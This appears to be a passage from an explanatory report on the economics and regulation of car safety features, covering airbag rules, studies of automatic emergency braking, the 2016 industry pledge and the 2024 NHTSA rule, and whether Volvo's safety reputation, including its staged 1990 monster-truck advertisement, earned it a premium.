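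Regulators knew about this danger before they issued the 1984 rule. In its analysis, NHTSA compared the airbag to a drug that saves many lives but has harmful side effects for a few people, and acknowledged that airbags could put a small number of children at greater risk. It expected few such cases, partly because nearly every state had passed a law on child seats.

The analysis also described ways to reduce the danger. An airbag could inflate gently in moderate crashes and use a second charge only in severe ones, as GM's passenger bag had done in 1974. A switch in the seat could detect a child and select the gentler setting, for less than $10 a car. NHTSA thought such features would take two to five years to develop, but the rule did not require them.

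The rule also encouraged powerful bags, because it was meant especially to protect people without belts. An unbelted adult moves forward faster and hits the bag harder, so the bag must fill quickly and stay firm. This conflicted with the Mercedes idea. Engineers could have made the bag softer if they could have assumed that everyone wore a belt.

In March 1997, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) temporarily changed the standard to let carmakers install weaker airbags. In May 2000, a permanent rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), required future airbags to pose less risk, particularly to small women and young children, and to protect everyone better in frontal crashes. NHTSA had described much of the necessary technology in 1984.

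## Automatic emergency braking at Volvo, Subaru and the rest of the industry

Unlike airbags, automatic emergency braking (AEB) works before a crash, applying the brakes when a driver fails to brake in time. Volvo made a low-speed version standard on one model in 2008, and Subaru sold a more capable system as an option. By 2023, twenty carmakers had put AEB in nearly all the new cars they sold in the United States, though no law required it. Their trade association is now challenging a rule that would require the systems to work at highway speeds.

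### How the car decides to brake

An AEB system scans the road ahead with cameras, radar, a laser sensor or some combination. Software picks out objects in the car's path, measures the distance to each, and works out how fast the gap is shrinking, called the closing speed. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision, the number of seconds left if neither vehicle changes speed.

Suppose a car traveling at 50 mph comes up behind a truck traveling at 20 mph. The closing speed is 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, so a gap of 132 feet leaves three seconds before a collision. Automatic emergency braking first warns the driver with a sound or a light. If the driver brakes too gently, the system brakes harder, and if the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes itself.

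The latest moment to start braking depends on the closing speed (v), the deceleration the tires can provide (a), and the short delay before the brakes bite (t):

gap needed = v² ÷ 2a + v × t

On a dry road a car can lose about 18 mph each second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car in the example must start braking 46 feet from the truck, about one second before impact. The same assumptions give these figures for a stationary obstacle:

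| Speed of the car | Gap needed to stop in time | Time to collision at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 10 feet | 0.5 seconds |
| 25 mph | 33 feet | 0.9 seconds |
| 62 mph | 179 feet | 2.0 seconds |

Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because the system must start braking so early. Two seconds before a potential impact, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. If the system brakes only once a collision is certain, the car will hit the obstacle. But braking whenever a collision seems possible will sometimes stop the car for nothing and risk it being hit from behind.

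### City Safety and EyeSight

Honda began offering a radar-based automatic braking system in Japan in 2003, before Volvo or Subaru sold one. Volvo made a simple version standard on the XC60 from the model's launch in 2008. The system, called City Safety, used a laser sensor behind the windshield and worked only below about 19 mph. It could prevent a collision if the difference in speed between the two vehicles was less than about 9 mph, and soften one above that.

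City Safety, which provided protection in slow traffic, was standard on the XC60. Volvo charged extra for a system, introduced on the S60 in 2010, that worked at higher speeds and could brake for pedestrians.

Subaru introduced EyeSight in Japan in the same year that Volvo introduced City Safety. It used two cameras behind the windshield and judged distance by comparing their images, much as human eyesight does. The cameras also ran a cruise control that kept a set distance from the car ahead, so buyers could use the system every day and not only in an emergency. In 2010 Subaru began selling an improved version in Japan for about ¥100,000 (roughly $1,100), and advertised it with a slogan about a car that doesn't crash.

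EyeSight reached the United States as an option on the more expensive versions of the 2013 Legacy and Outback. By 2017, according to NHTSA, 47 percent of Subaru's American light vehicles had AEB good enough to count toward an industry pledge, compared with 2 percent of Ford's.

### What insurance claims and police reports showed

How the two companies sold their systems also affected how well researchers could measure their effects. City Safety was standard on the XC60, so buyers had not specifically chosen automatic braking, but researchers had no XC60 without it for comparison. The Highway Loss Data Institute instead compared the XC60 with other midsize luxury SUVs, and in 2011 it reported 27 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 51 percent fewer for injuries to other people.

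Some of that gap could have arisen because Volvo buyers drive more gently than buyers of rival SUVs. When the institute repeated the comparison with more data, the reduction in property damage claims was only about 15 percent. Claims are a better measure here than they were for anti-lock brakes, because City Safety was designed for the minor collisions that cause most claims. They also measure the benefit to people other than the buyer, since liability insurance pays for harm to others.

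The institute compared Subarus of the same model with and without EyeSight. Cars with the system had about 35 percent fewer injury claims that probably involved pedestrians. The comparison removed differences between models, but not differences between people who paid for EyeSight and people who didn't.

Insurers do not always know what kind of crash led to a claim, but police reports usually record it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used such reports to study rear-end crashes and found that warning and automatic braking together cut them by half, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light Duty Vehicles*. IIHS researchers estimated a reduction of 27 percent for a warning alone and 43 percent for low-speed braking systems like City Safety.

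### The pooled study

The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covered 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and matched them with police reports from 16 states. Subaru took part, but Volvo did not, so the results do not cover its City Safety system.

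As Kahane had done for anti-lock brakes, PARTS used a control group of crashes that the system should not affect, in this case those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio for cars with AEB was 58 percent lower. But these cars were newer, and their drivers and roads may have differed. After adjusting for such factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 50). The reduction rose from 46 percent for the 2015–2017 model years to 52 percent for 2021–2023.

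The comparison would overstate AEB's benefit if sudden automatic stops caused more cars to be hit from behind, because that would enlarge the control group. PARTS later checked its method against actual mileage. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a 50 percent reduction by mileage and 48 percent by the crash-based method, so any such distortion must be small.

A second analysis, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), looked at injury severity in the same kind of crash.

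| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

AEB has a much better record than anti-lock brakes, which had almost no effect on deaths. It also halves the total number of crashes, so it prevents crashes as well as making them less severe.

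The results for pedestrians are far weaker. In the raw counts, cars with pedestrian AEB had about 26 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. The adjustments reduced the difference to 9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. This casts some doubt on the 35 percent reduction found in insurance claims for EyeSight, although Subaru's system may have been better than average.

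PARTS had data on whether a car had AEB but not on whether the driver had switched it off, so these figures measure the effect of having it installed. Few recent cars lack AEB, so the comparison for new models depends more on statistical adjustment. The partners decide by consensus what to study, and they publish only combined results, so a buyer cannot learn from PARTS which carmaker's system works best.

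In the combined results, AEB was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Effectiveness fell by about 4 percent for each extra 1,000 pounds of the car's rated weight. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of those that rear-ended another vehicle on wintry roads, on curves and with older drivers. PARTS did not estimate effectiveness in that analysis, but the pattern on slippery roads is to be expected, because a car needs much more distance to stop on ice, even if its sensors detect the obstacle early.

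### How ratings made the feature visible

In 2013, IIHS began testing automatic emergency braking, which buyers can hardly test themselves at a dealership. It drove cars toward a soft target at 12 and 25 mph and rated their systems basic, advanced or superior. The Volvo XC60 earned an advanced rating with City Safety alone and a superior rating with the optional system. Subaru's Legacy and Outback earned superior ratings with EyeSight. For the 2014 model year, IIHS made front crash prevention a condition of its highest award, which carmakers often cite in their advertising.

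PARTS found that AEB was less effective on models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests, which suggests that the test results can help buyers judge how well AEB works on the road. But AEB was more effective than average on models with no recorded result, so the link is uncertain.

Ratings also lose their value once most cars pass. IIHS began testing pedestrian braking in 2019 and later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced its original vehicle-to-vehicle test with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, two of the cases in which PARTS had found AEB weak. Carmakers have improved their systems in response, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), although IIHS has an interest in showing that its tests work.

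### The 2016 pledge

Because safety ratings benefit the carmakers that choose to compete on them, NHTSA and IIHS negotiated a voluntary commitment on automatic emergency braking to reach the others. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015 and another ten in March 2016. According to NHTSA, the twenty represented more than 99 percent of the American market.

Each company promised to put AEB and a collision warning in at least 95 percent of its light vehicles (rated at up to 8,500 pounds when loaded) in the production year starting September 2022. Heavier vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups, had until the production year starting September 2025. The companies reported their own progress, and NHTSA published the reports.

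The performance requirement was modest, since a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of the two IIHS tests or by 5 mph in both. A car that hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test could therefore pass. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* states that an advanced rating was enough and that the pledge did not cover pedestrian detection. City Safety had earned an advanced rating three years before the pledge.

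Consumer advocates objected to the voluntary pledge from the beginning. In January 2016 a group that included Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency for a binding standard, arguing that nobody could enforce a voluntary one. NHTSA answered such criticism by saying that the pledge would make AEB standard equipment three years sooner than regulation could. It later rejected the petition.

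All twenty carmakers kept the promise for light vehicles. The table combines the yearly announcements, including IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), and Automotive Fleet's *Ford and Honda Meet Autobrake Pledge to Boost Safety*.

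| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that first passed 95 percent | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

Volvo's early start suggests that some of these companies would have fitted AEB without the pledge. The best evidence that the pledge made a difference comes from the slowest companies. Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, fitted AEB to 43 percent of its vehicles in 2021 and more than 95 percent a year later. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche also made large increases in the pledge's final year. Companies that were only following demand would be unlikely to all make such large increases just before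 the deadline.

Stellantis also completed the stage for heavier vehicles, fitting AEB to all those it built in the year to August 2026. Only five of the twenty companies sell vehicles of that size in the United States, and the other four had finished earlier. A company could meet the target by counting all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds together, even if many of the heaviest had no AEB.

### The 2024 rule and the lawsuit

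Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in the spring of 2024. According to Harris and colleagues, a new car or light truck must:

- avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph
- brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent
- detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph

The rule covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds and set a deadline of September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The official cost of $354 million a year works out to less than $1 million per life saved, even without counting the prevented injuries. But 360 is less than 1 percent of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024.

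The carmakers object mainly to the 62 mph test. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) reported that their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the requirement "practically impossible with available technology". The group's president predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without doing much for safety. Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency made some changes in November 2024 but left the rule largely as it was.

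On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), highlighted the industry's voluntary commitment. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing". The new administration took office three days after the filing and began a review. The court put the case on hold on February 28, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

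On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking requirements. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so it could still weaken the tests.

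NHTSA's stated reason is that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. In 2024 the agency had cited existing cars' performance as evidence that a tough standard was practicable. The new tests are a good reason to doubt that most current cars would pass, but they are weaker evidence about 2029 models, because carmakers had little reason to meet the standard four years early while its future was uncertain.

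Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) and pointed out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that the rule is easy to meet, since a car can have AEB that falls far short of stopping it from 62 mph. The coalition's stronger point is that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also have to detect and brake for obstacles.

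### Pledge and rule compared

| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most vehicles | Production year starting September 2022 | September 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA adopts its proposal |
| Time from announcement to deadline | 6.5 years | 5.3 years, or 7.3 years |
| Coverage | 95 percent of the vehicles of 20 companies | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Braking for vehicles | Slow by 10 mph in one test, at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 62 mph |
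| Braking for pedestrians | None required | Day and night, at up to 45 mph |
| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | It cannot legally sell the vehicle |

The pledge put AEB in new cars at least six years before the rule will, but this does not show that the pledge was faster than an earlier rule would have been. NHTSA could have written a modest standard in 2016, and the pledge may have made one seem less urgent. After 2021, the agency took about two and a half years to issue the rule and set the deadline about five years later. On the same timetable, a rule started in 2016 would have made AEB compulsory around 2024.

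The two differ in coverage by only a few percent of new vehicles, but the rule is much stricter. It requires the brakes to absorb all the energy of a car moving at 62 mph, which is about six times the energy of one moving at 25 mph.

Most cars in the PARTS data came from the years when the pledge, with its weak standard, was the only national requirement, yet AEB halved their rear-end crashes. Many carmakers had gone well beyond the minimum, probably because it earned them better ratings and because a system that can stop a car from 12 mph already has most of the parts needed to do more.

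Pedestrians gained much less. The pledge did not cover them, car buyers have little reason to pay to protect them, and the systems that carmakers installed anyway prevented only about one pedestrian crash in eleven. The rule could add the most protection for pedestrians, since it requires braking for them in the dark, where the 2025 models fell short in NHTSA's tests.

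## Whether a reputation for safety paid

Volvo took an early lead in automatic emergency braking (AEB), but by 2023 almost every carmaker selling in the United States had caught up. Whether a carmaker gains by moving early depends on whether buyers pay more for a safety feature, whether a brand known for safety can charge more for the whole car, whether the firm makes more profit, and whether its advantage lasts once rivals fit the same equipment. A carmaker can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Buyers might pay $300 for a device that costs $400 to fit, or a firm might profit for three years and then lose its lead.

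### What buyers pay for a lower risk of death

Far more people told interviewers they wanted airbags than had bought them from GM. Economists therefore prefer to estimate the value buyers place on safety from car prices, using hedonic regression, a statistical method that divides a product's price among its qualities. They collect the price, size, power, fuel economy and death rate of many models, then estimate how much more a car sells for when its death rate is lower and everything else is the same.

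Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car costs $600 more than an otherwise identical one and lowers its owner's lifetime risk of dying in it by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand buyers would together pay an extra $6 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It measures what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would pay to escape certain death.

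Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, made the first estimate of the value of a statistical life from the car market, $3.357 million in 1986 dollars. They compared sticker prices and dealer costs with the number of fatal accidents per car sold. Dreyfus and Viscusi (1995) studied almost 3,000 households from a federal energy survey. They used second-hand values and deaths per car on the road, and included nonfatal injuries. A 2018 study, *Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life*, converts the 1990 estimate to $6.6 million and the 1995 estimate to $5.6 million in 2009 dollars.

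Dreyfus and Viscusi also estimated that buyers discount future benefits by 11 to 17 percent a year, so protection in the later years of a car's life adds little to what they will pay today. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that driver's airbags prevented about 20 deaths a year per million cars. At Dreyfus and Viscusi's values, ten years of that protection would be worth roughly $520 to $660 to a buyer in 2009 dollars. In 1984, NHTSA estimated that a driver's airbag would add the equivalent of about $490 in 2009 dollars to the price of a car. If these figures are right, the airbag was only just worth buying, so it is no surprise that carmakers disagreed about whether it would sell.

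Hedonic estimates can easily be wrong because safe cars also tend to be large, quiet and well finished. If the researcher leaves out a quality that buyers pay for, the estimated price of safety will include what they paid for that quality. According to *Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life*, neither of the earlier studies controlled for such factors.

Death rates also depend on who drives the car. If cautious people buy expensive sedans, those sedans will have few deaths even if they protect no better than cheap cars, and the regression will show a safety premium even if buyers paid none. But a single model has few deaths a year, so its death rate is partly luck, and this noise makes the link between price and safety look weaker than it is. The method also assumes that buyers know the risks of the cars they compare.

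The 2018 study instead combined each household's choice of vehicle from those on the market with data on mileage, used-car prices, crash-test results and deaths among drivers of the same age. Its estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from $1.5 million to $19.2 million, rising from youth to middle age and then falling. A carmaker selling safety may therefore sell well to middle-aged buyers but poorly to young ones. However, young people may know the risks but believe that crashes happen to others, and the study cannot separate that belief from a low value placed on safety.

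### The price of an airbag

Airbags allow a more direct test because they spread through the car market within a decade. Mannering and Winston (1995) concluded in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that carmakers offered them because consumers would pay, and that willingness to pay rose as people heard about real crashes from friends and the news. Surveys support the second conclusion, as the share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag rose from 29 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 1992.

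Mannering and Winston's broader claim, that the market worked efficiently and regulation deserved little credit, is harder to accept. The 1984 rule had already forced carmakers to choose between airbags and automatic belts, so demand only helps explain why they chose airbags, the more expensive device. Rohlfs and colleagues note that Chrysler gave regulation as the main reason for its decision.

Rohlfs and colleagues tried to isolate the price of an airbag by comparing used cars of the same model built just before and just after the airbag was introduced. A simpler comparison across all models would have been misleading, because cars with a driver's airbag were also 22 percentage points more likely to have anti-lock brakes and weighed 94 pounds more. Most such differences disappeared when the researchers compared neighboring years of the same model, although some link with anti-lock brakes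 remained.

The researchers estimated that a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price of a used car in 1991, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year and dropped below zero in the early 2000s. Their explanation is that the few airbag cars of 1991 went to the people who wanted them most, and that as airbags became common, sellers had to attract buyers who were less and less interested in them.

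The decline is more believable than the figures at either end. The study's price data start in 1993, so the 1991 premium must come from extending a trend backward. Even a $2,000 premium would have been about four times NHTSA's estimated price for the device, yet Ford and GM said at the time that customers would not cover the cost. The negative premium is also odd, because although news of children killed by airbags turned some people against them, only 1 percent of American adults in a survey of 1998 and 1999 called airbags "not at all effective". Some of the apparent dislike probably reflects other differences between older and newer cars.

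Buyers seem to pay for safety features, at least once they know what the features do. Every hedonic study described here finds that the typical buyer places a positive value on them, and nearly half of American Subarus had qualifying AEB by 2017, when it was still often an option. The best evidence against this is GM's airbag, which almost nobody ordered, but GM marketed it so poorly that its low sales are weak evidence of what a well-understood device is worth.

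### Safe cars and safe drivers

A brand's reputation for safety rests partly on how many people die in its cars. According to Science Serving Society's *Environment, roadway, and vehicle*, the worst model had more than six times as many fatal crashes per registered car as the best. Engineering can account for only part of such a gap. If a carmaker sold the same car under two names, and one name attracted drivers who crashed half as often, the car would appear twice as safe under that name.

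The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has published driver death rates by model for many years. In its figures for 2011 models, nine had no driver deaths in four years, including the Volvo XC90, the Subaru Legacy and the Mercedes-Benz GL-Class. The average was 28 driver deaths per million cars a year, and the Kia Rio, a small, cheap car, had 149.

The three brands' presence on this list is good publicity but weak evidence about their engineering. The institute included models with as little as 100,000 car-years on the road. A model with an average death rate would have about 2.8 deaths over that many car-years, and would have none about 6 percent of the time by chance. The GL-Class and the XC90 were also heavy, expensive family vehicles, which few young men drive, while the Rio was light and attracted buyers with less money. Weight protects a car's occupants, but it has little to do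 with a reputation for pioneering safety features.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) examined who bought safety equipment. The study matched survey responses from 1,307 drivers in Washington State with official accident records for 1992 to 1996. About 270 drivers switched to a car with an airbag during those years, and about as many switched to one with anti-lock brakes. Married people were more likely to have both features, and people with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers with traffic violations, young men and people with low incomes were no more likely than others to buy either.

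This selection effect makes the equipment look better than it is. Rohlfs and colleagues found a similar pattern in national data, where families whose cars had airbags earned more and had up to half a year more schooling than other families.

Winston and colleagues went further and claimed that drivers had used up the benefit of airbags and anti-lock brakes by driving more aggressively, because they found no statistically significant effect of either feature on collisions or injuries. But their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, with a margin of error running from a 69 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase.

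By their own account, 20 percent is also the reduction in injuries that NHTSA's engineers had originally predicted. The result therefore fits airbags working exactly as designed just as well as it fits drivers canceling out the benefit. Rohlfs and colleagues made a preliminary check of deaths in other vehicles, which should have risen if people with airbags drove more dangerously, and found no systematic increase. The Washington study is good evidence about who bought safety features but very weak evidence about their effects.

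Two of the same researchers, Maheshri and Winston, have since extended the criticism to most road-safety research in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026). They object that police reports cover only people who crashed, and so omit every crash that a careful driver or a good car avoided. They reject even the usual corrections, such as comparing a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car. If people drive faster because they are belted, they may have crashes they would otherwise have avoided, and researchers cannot detect this from crash data alone.

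The objection is sound for claims about how many lives a feature saves in total. It matters less for whether a belt or an airbag protects a person once a crash has begun, because there the physics and crash tests are consistent with the road data. Maheshri and Winston also warn policymakers not to rush to require automated safety features on the basis of flawed estimates. But a flawed estimate can be too low as well as too high, and they accept that simple forms of automation reduce accidents and deaths.

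The selection effect can benefit a carmaker. A reputation for safety attracts careful drivers, and their low death rates in the tables strengthen that reputation. Part of Volvo's good record could therefore come from how carefully its customers drive. The same effect means that early safety equipment tends to go to careful drivers, who need it least.

### The monster-truck advertisement

Buyers who cannot test a car's crash protection have to trust someone else's demonstration. In October 1990 Volvo's American company began showing a television commercial in which a pickup truck with giant tires, called Bear Foot, drove over a row of cars and crushed every roof except that of a Volvo 240 station wagon. Baue's *Volvo Cars of North America* reproduces the voice-over, which presented this as a real event on June 12, 1990, at which a Volvo had spoiled "an otherwise perfect car-crushing exhibition".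 The slogan was "a car you can believe in".

There had been no exhibition. According to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990), the production crew reinforced the roofs of three old Volvos, first with wooden beams and then with steel, and removed the roof pillars from the other cars. The attorney general of Texas, Jim Mattox, sued after receiving a tip. Volvo withdrew the advertisements, paid the state $316,250 for its investigation, and bought space in 19 Texas newspapers and two national ones to apologize. According to TIME (2013), the Federal Trade Commission fined Volvo and its advertising agency $150,000 for each deceptive advertisement in 1991.

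William Hoover, a senior vice-president, said that Volvo had learned only about a week earlier that the agency and the production company had altered the cars. He also said that the commercial dramatized a real event in Vermont in September 1988. An unmodified Volvo may well have survived that event, but viewers in 1990 could not tell whether the roof had been reinforced for the commercial. A tip and a state investigation, rather than buyers, exposed the alterations.

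The fraud shows how little a buyer could learn from a carmaker's own demonstration. It does not show that Volvos were unsafe, and it did not concern a safety feature that Volvo had failed to fit. The penalties were small for a carmaker, so the main risk to Volvo was to its reputation. It is impossible to tell from sales figures how much damage the scandal did, because a recession had begun in the United States three months before the first broadcast.

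### Whether the brand earned a premium

A good test of a brand premium would compare the prices of two equally safe cars, only one of them from a make famous for safety. None of the price studies did this. They estimated the value of a low death rate, which a buyer can get from any make.

Volvo's history offers some indirect evidence that a reputation for safety paid. The company remained a small carmaker selling fairly expensive cars for decades while many others of its size disappeared or became part of larger groups, and safety was the quality people most associated with it. But people also bought Volvos for their durability, roomy station wagons and Scandinavian design.

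Mercedes-Benz is an even harder case because its buyers paid high prices before the company sold anti-lock brakes or airbags, and they also got powerful engines, expensive interiors and status. The 2018 study listed Mercedes as a luxury brand but not Volvo, so in such a comparison, part of what people paid for Volvo's comfort and prestige could look like payment for safety.

Subaru looks like the best example of a mass-market firm that gained from safety, but EyeSight cannot explain its growth before 2012 and may explain only a little of its growth afterward. Subaru's American sales rose from about 188,000 in 2008 to about 336,000 in 2012, when EyeSight had only just arrived in the United States, and to about 700,000 in 2019. Its advertising emphasized crash-test awards, but by 2012 it had also introduced larger models designed for Americans and a popular new advertising campaign, and nearly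 all its cars came with all-wheel drive.

All three companies advertised safety for decades, which is some evidence that it earned them a brand premium. However, nobody has separated the effect of safety from the other reasons people buy their cars. Volvo probably earns a modest premium of unknown size, but there is little basis for attributing Mercedes's prices to safety.

### Volvo's profits

Volvo's value fell by nearly three-quarters between 1999 and 2010, although its reputation for safety hardly changed in that period. Its value then rose about tenfold. This suggests that safety was not the main source of the company's value. The figures in the table are rounded and not adjusted for inflation or debt.

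| Year | Event | Value of Volvo Cars | Cars sold that year | Value per car sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Ford buys it from the Volvo group | $6.45 billion | 400,000 | $16,000 |
| 2010 | Geely, a Chinese carmaker, buys it from Ford | $1.8 billion | 374,000 | $4,800 |
| 2021 | Shares begin trading in Stockholm | $18 billion | 699,000 | $26,000 |

Geely ended up paying about $1.5 billion for Volvo in 2010, a price that partly reflected Ford's need to sell businesses to survive the financial crisis. But Volvo had also been losing customers. Its American sales fell from about 139,000 cars in 2004 to about 54,000 in 2010, and its share of the American market fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 percent. Under Geely, Volvo grew by investing in new SUVs and selling many more cars in China. In 2024 it sold about 763,000 cars, its highest total, but still only about 1 percent of new cars sold worldwide.

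Volvo Cars (2026) reported an operating loss of SEK 3.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, excluding joint ventures and one-off items. A year earlier, it made a profit of SEK 5.8 billion on the same basis. Its margin fell from 6.7 percent to −5.6 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Volvo Cars Swings to SEK 5.6 Billion Q3 Loss* (2026), retail sales fell 11 percent, to 141,300 cars. Volvo therefore went from earning about SEK 37,000 per car to losing about SEK 26,000.

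The causes had little to do with safety. *沃尔沃新增50亿瑞典克朗成本削减计划* (孙, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, lists a price war with local electric brands in China, American tariffs, the end of American subsidies for electric cars, and a SEK 1.1 billion write-down of fuel-economy credits. Volvo responded with plans to save another SEK 5 billion and cut about 2,500 jobs.

A carmaker's total profit is a crude measure of whether safety paid, because Volvo might have done worse without its reputation. The best argument that it did pay is that Volvo's three-point belt was cheap and gave the company a distinctive place in the market for decades, so even a small premium on each car would have covered the cost many times over. An expensive feature would need a much larger premium. A driver's airbag at NHTSA's estimated price could roughly pay for itself if buyers valued it as much as Dreyfus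 and Viscusi's figures imply.

The strongest argument that a reputation for safety did not pay is that no company's accounts show a profit from safety. Ford's market share in 1956 is not evidence either way, GM probably lost money on every airbag it sold, and nobody has shown that Chrysler's airbags raised its sales. Volvo's results have risen and fallen with exchange rates, new models, tariffs and the Chinese market. Cheap safety features were probably profitable for Volvo, but it is unclear whether expensive ones were.

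### How long the lead lasted

Rivals eventually matched each feature, usually with help from suppliers or regulators. For about five years, Volvo was almost the only carmaker selling cars with the three-point belt in Sweden. Every other carmaker in the AEB pledge met the target within four years of Volvo doing so. The airbag's price premium shrank every year as more cars had one. Carmakers should expect this of any feature that others can copy, and a mandate eventually removes any remaining advantage.

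A reputation for safety can outlast a carmaker's lead in equipment. People still associated Volvo with safety decades after every car had three-point belts. But crash-test ratings may be reducing this advantage. Independent tests helped early adopters prove their claims and also let rivals show that they had caught up. Buyers who can look up a score have less need to rely on a brand's reputation, and in recent years cheap makes have often earned the same top awards as Volvo.

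Volvo has tried to renew its lead in safety by limiting its new cars to 112 mph (180 km/h) since 2020, which few rivals wanted to copy. The cap costs almost nothing to install, and much of its benefit goes to other road users. It does not seem to have done the company lasting harm, as Volvo sold about 709,000 cars in 2023, compared with 705,000 in 2019. But the pandemic and a chip shortage disrupted sales in between, so a small loss of customers who like to drive fast would not show up in these figures.

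A more expensive attempt failed. Volvo made lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, standard on its large electric SUV, the EX90, and estimated that it could reduce accidents with serious injuries or deaths by up to 20 percent. In the fall of 2025, its American supplier, Luminar, disclosed that lidar would become an option from April 2026. Volvo then removed it from the 2026 EX90 and the ES90 sedan and ended its contract with Luminar.

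Volvo said it wanted to limit its supply-chain risk and that Luminar had failed to meet its obligations. Luminar disputed this, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The bankruptcy makes Volvo's explanation plausible. But Volvo had earlier planned to make lidar optional, which suggests that cost or weak demand also played a part. A carmaker worried only about supply would have little reason to keep selling the sensor as an extra.

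In China, Volvo is now following other companies in driver assistance, a technology closely related to safety. It plans six models specifically for Chinese buyers, the first two due in mid-2027, with local software and driver-assistance systems. Volvo would have less reason to do this if its own systems were clearly ahead, although Chinese drivers may simply want software designed for their roads.

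A carmaker that introduces a safety feature first has usually kept its lead for only a few years, too short a time to recover a large investment unless buyers pay well for the feature from the start. The strongest evidence for a longer advantage is Volvo's reputation for safety, which lasted through three owners and a faked advertisement. Volvo still lost more than half its American sales between 2004 and 2010.

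## The smog-device agreement and other sharing between carmakers

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to use each other's pollution-control patents without payment, which meant that none of them could keep a lasting lead in the technology. Volvo's free seat belt patent is reputed to have spread the belt quickly, but in 1969 the Justice Department accused the American companies of using their agreement to hold back pollution-control devices.

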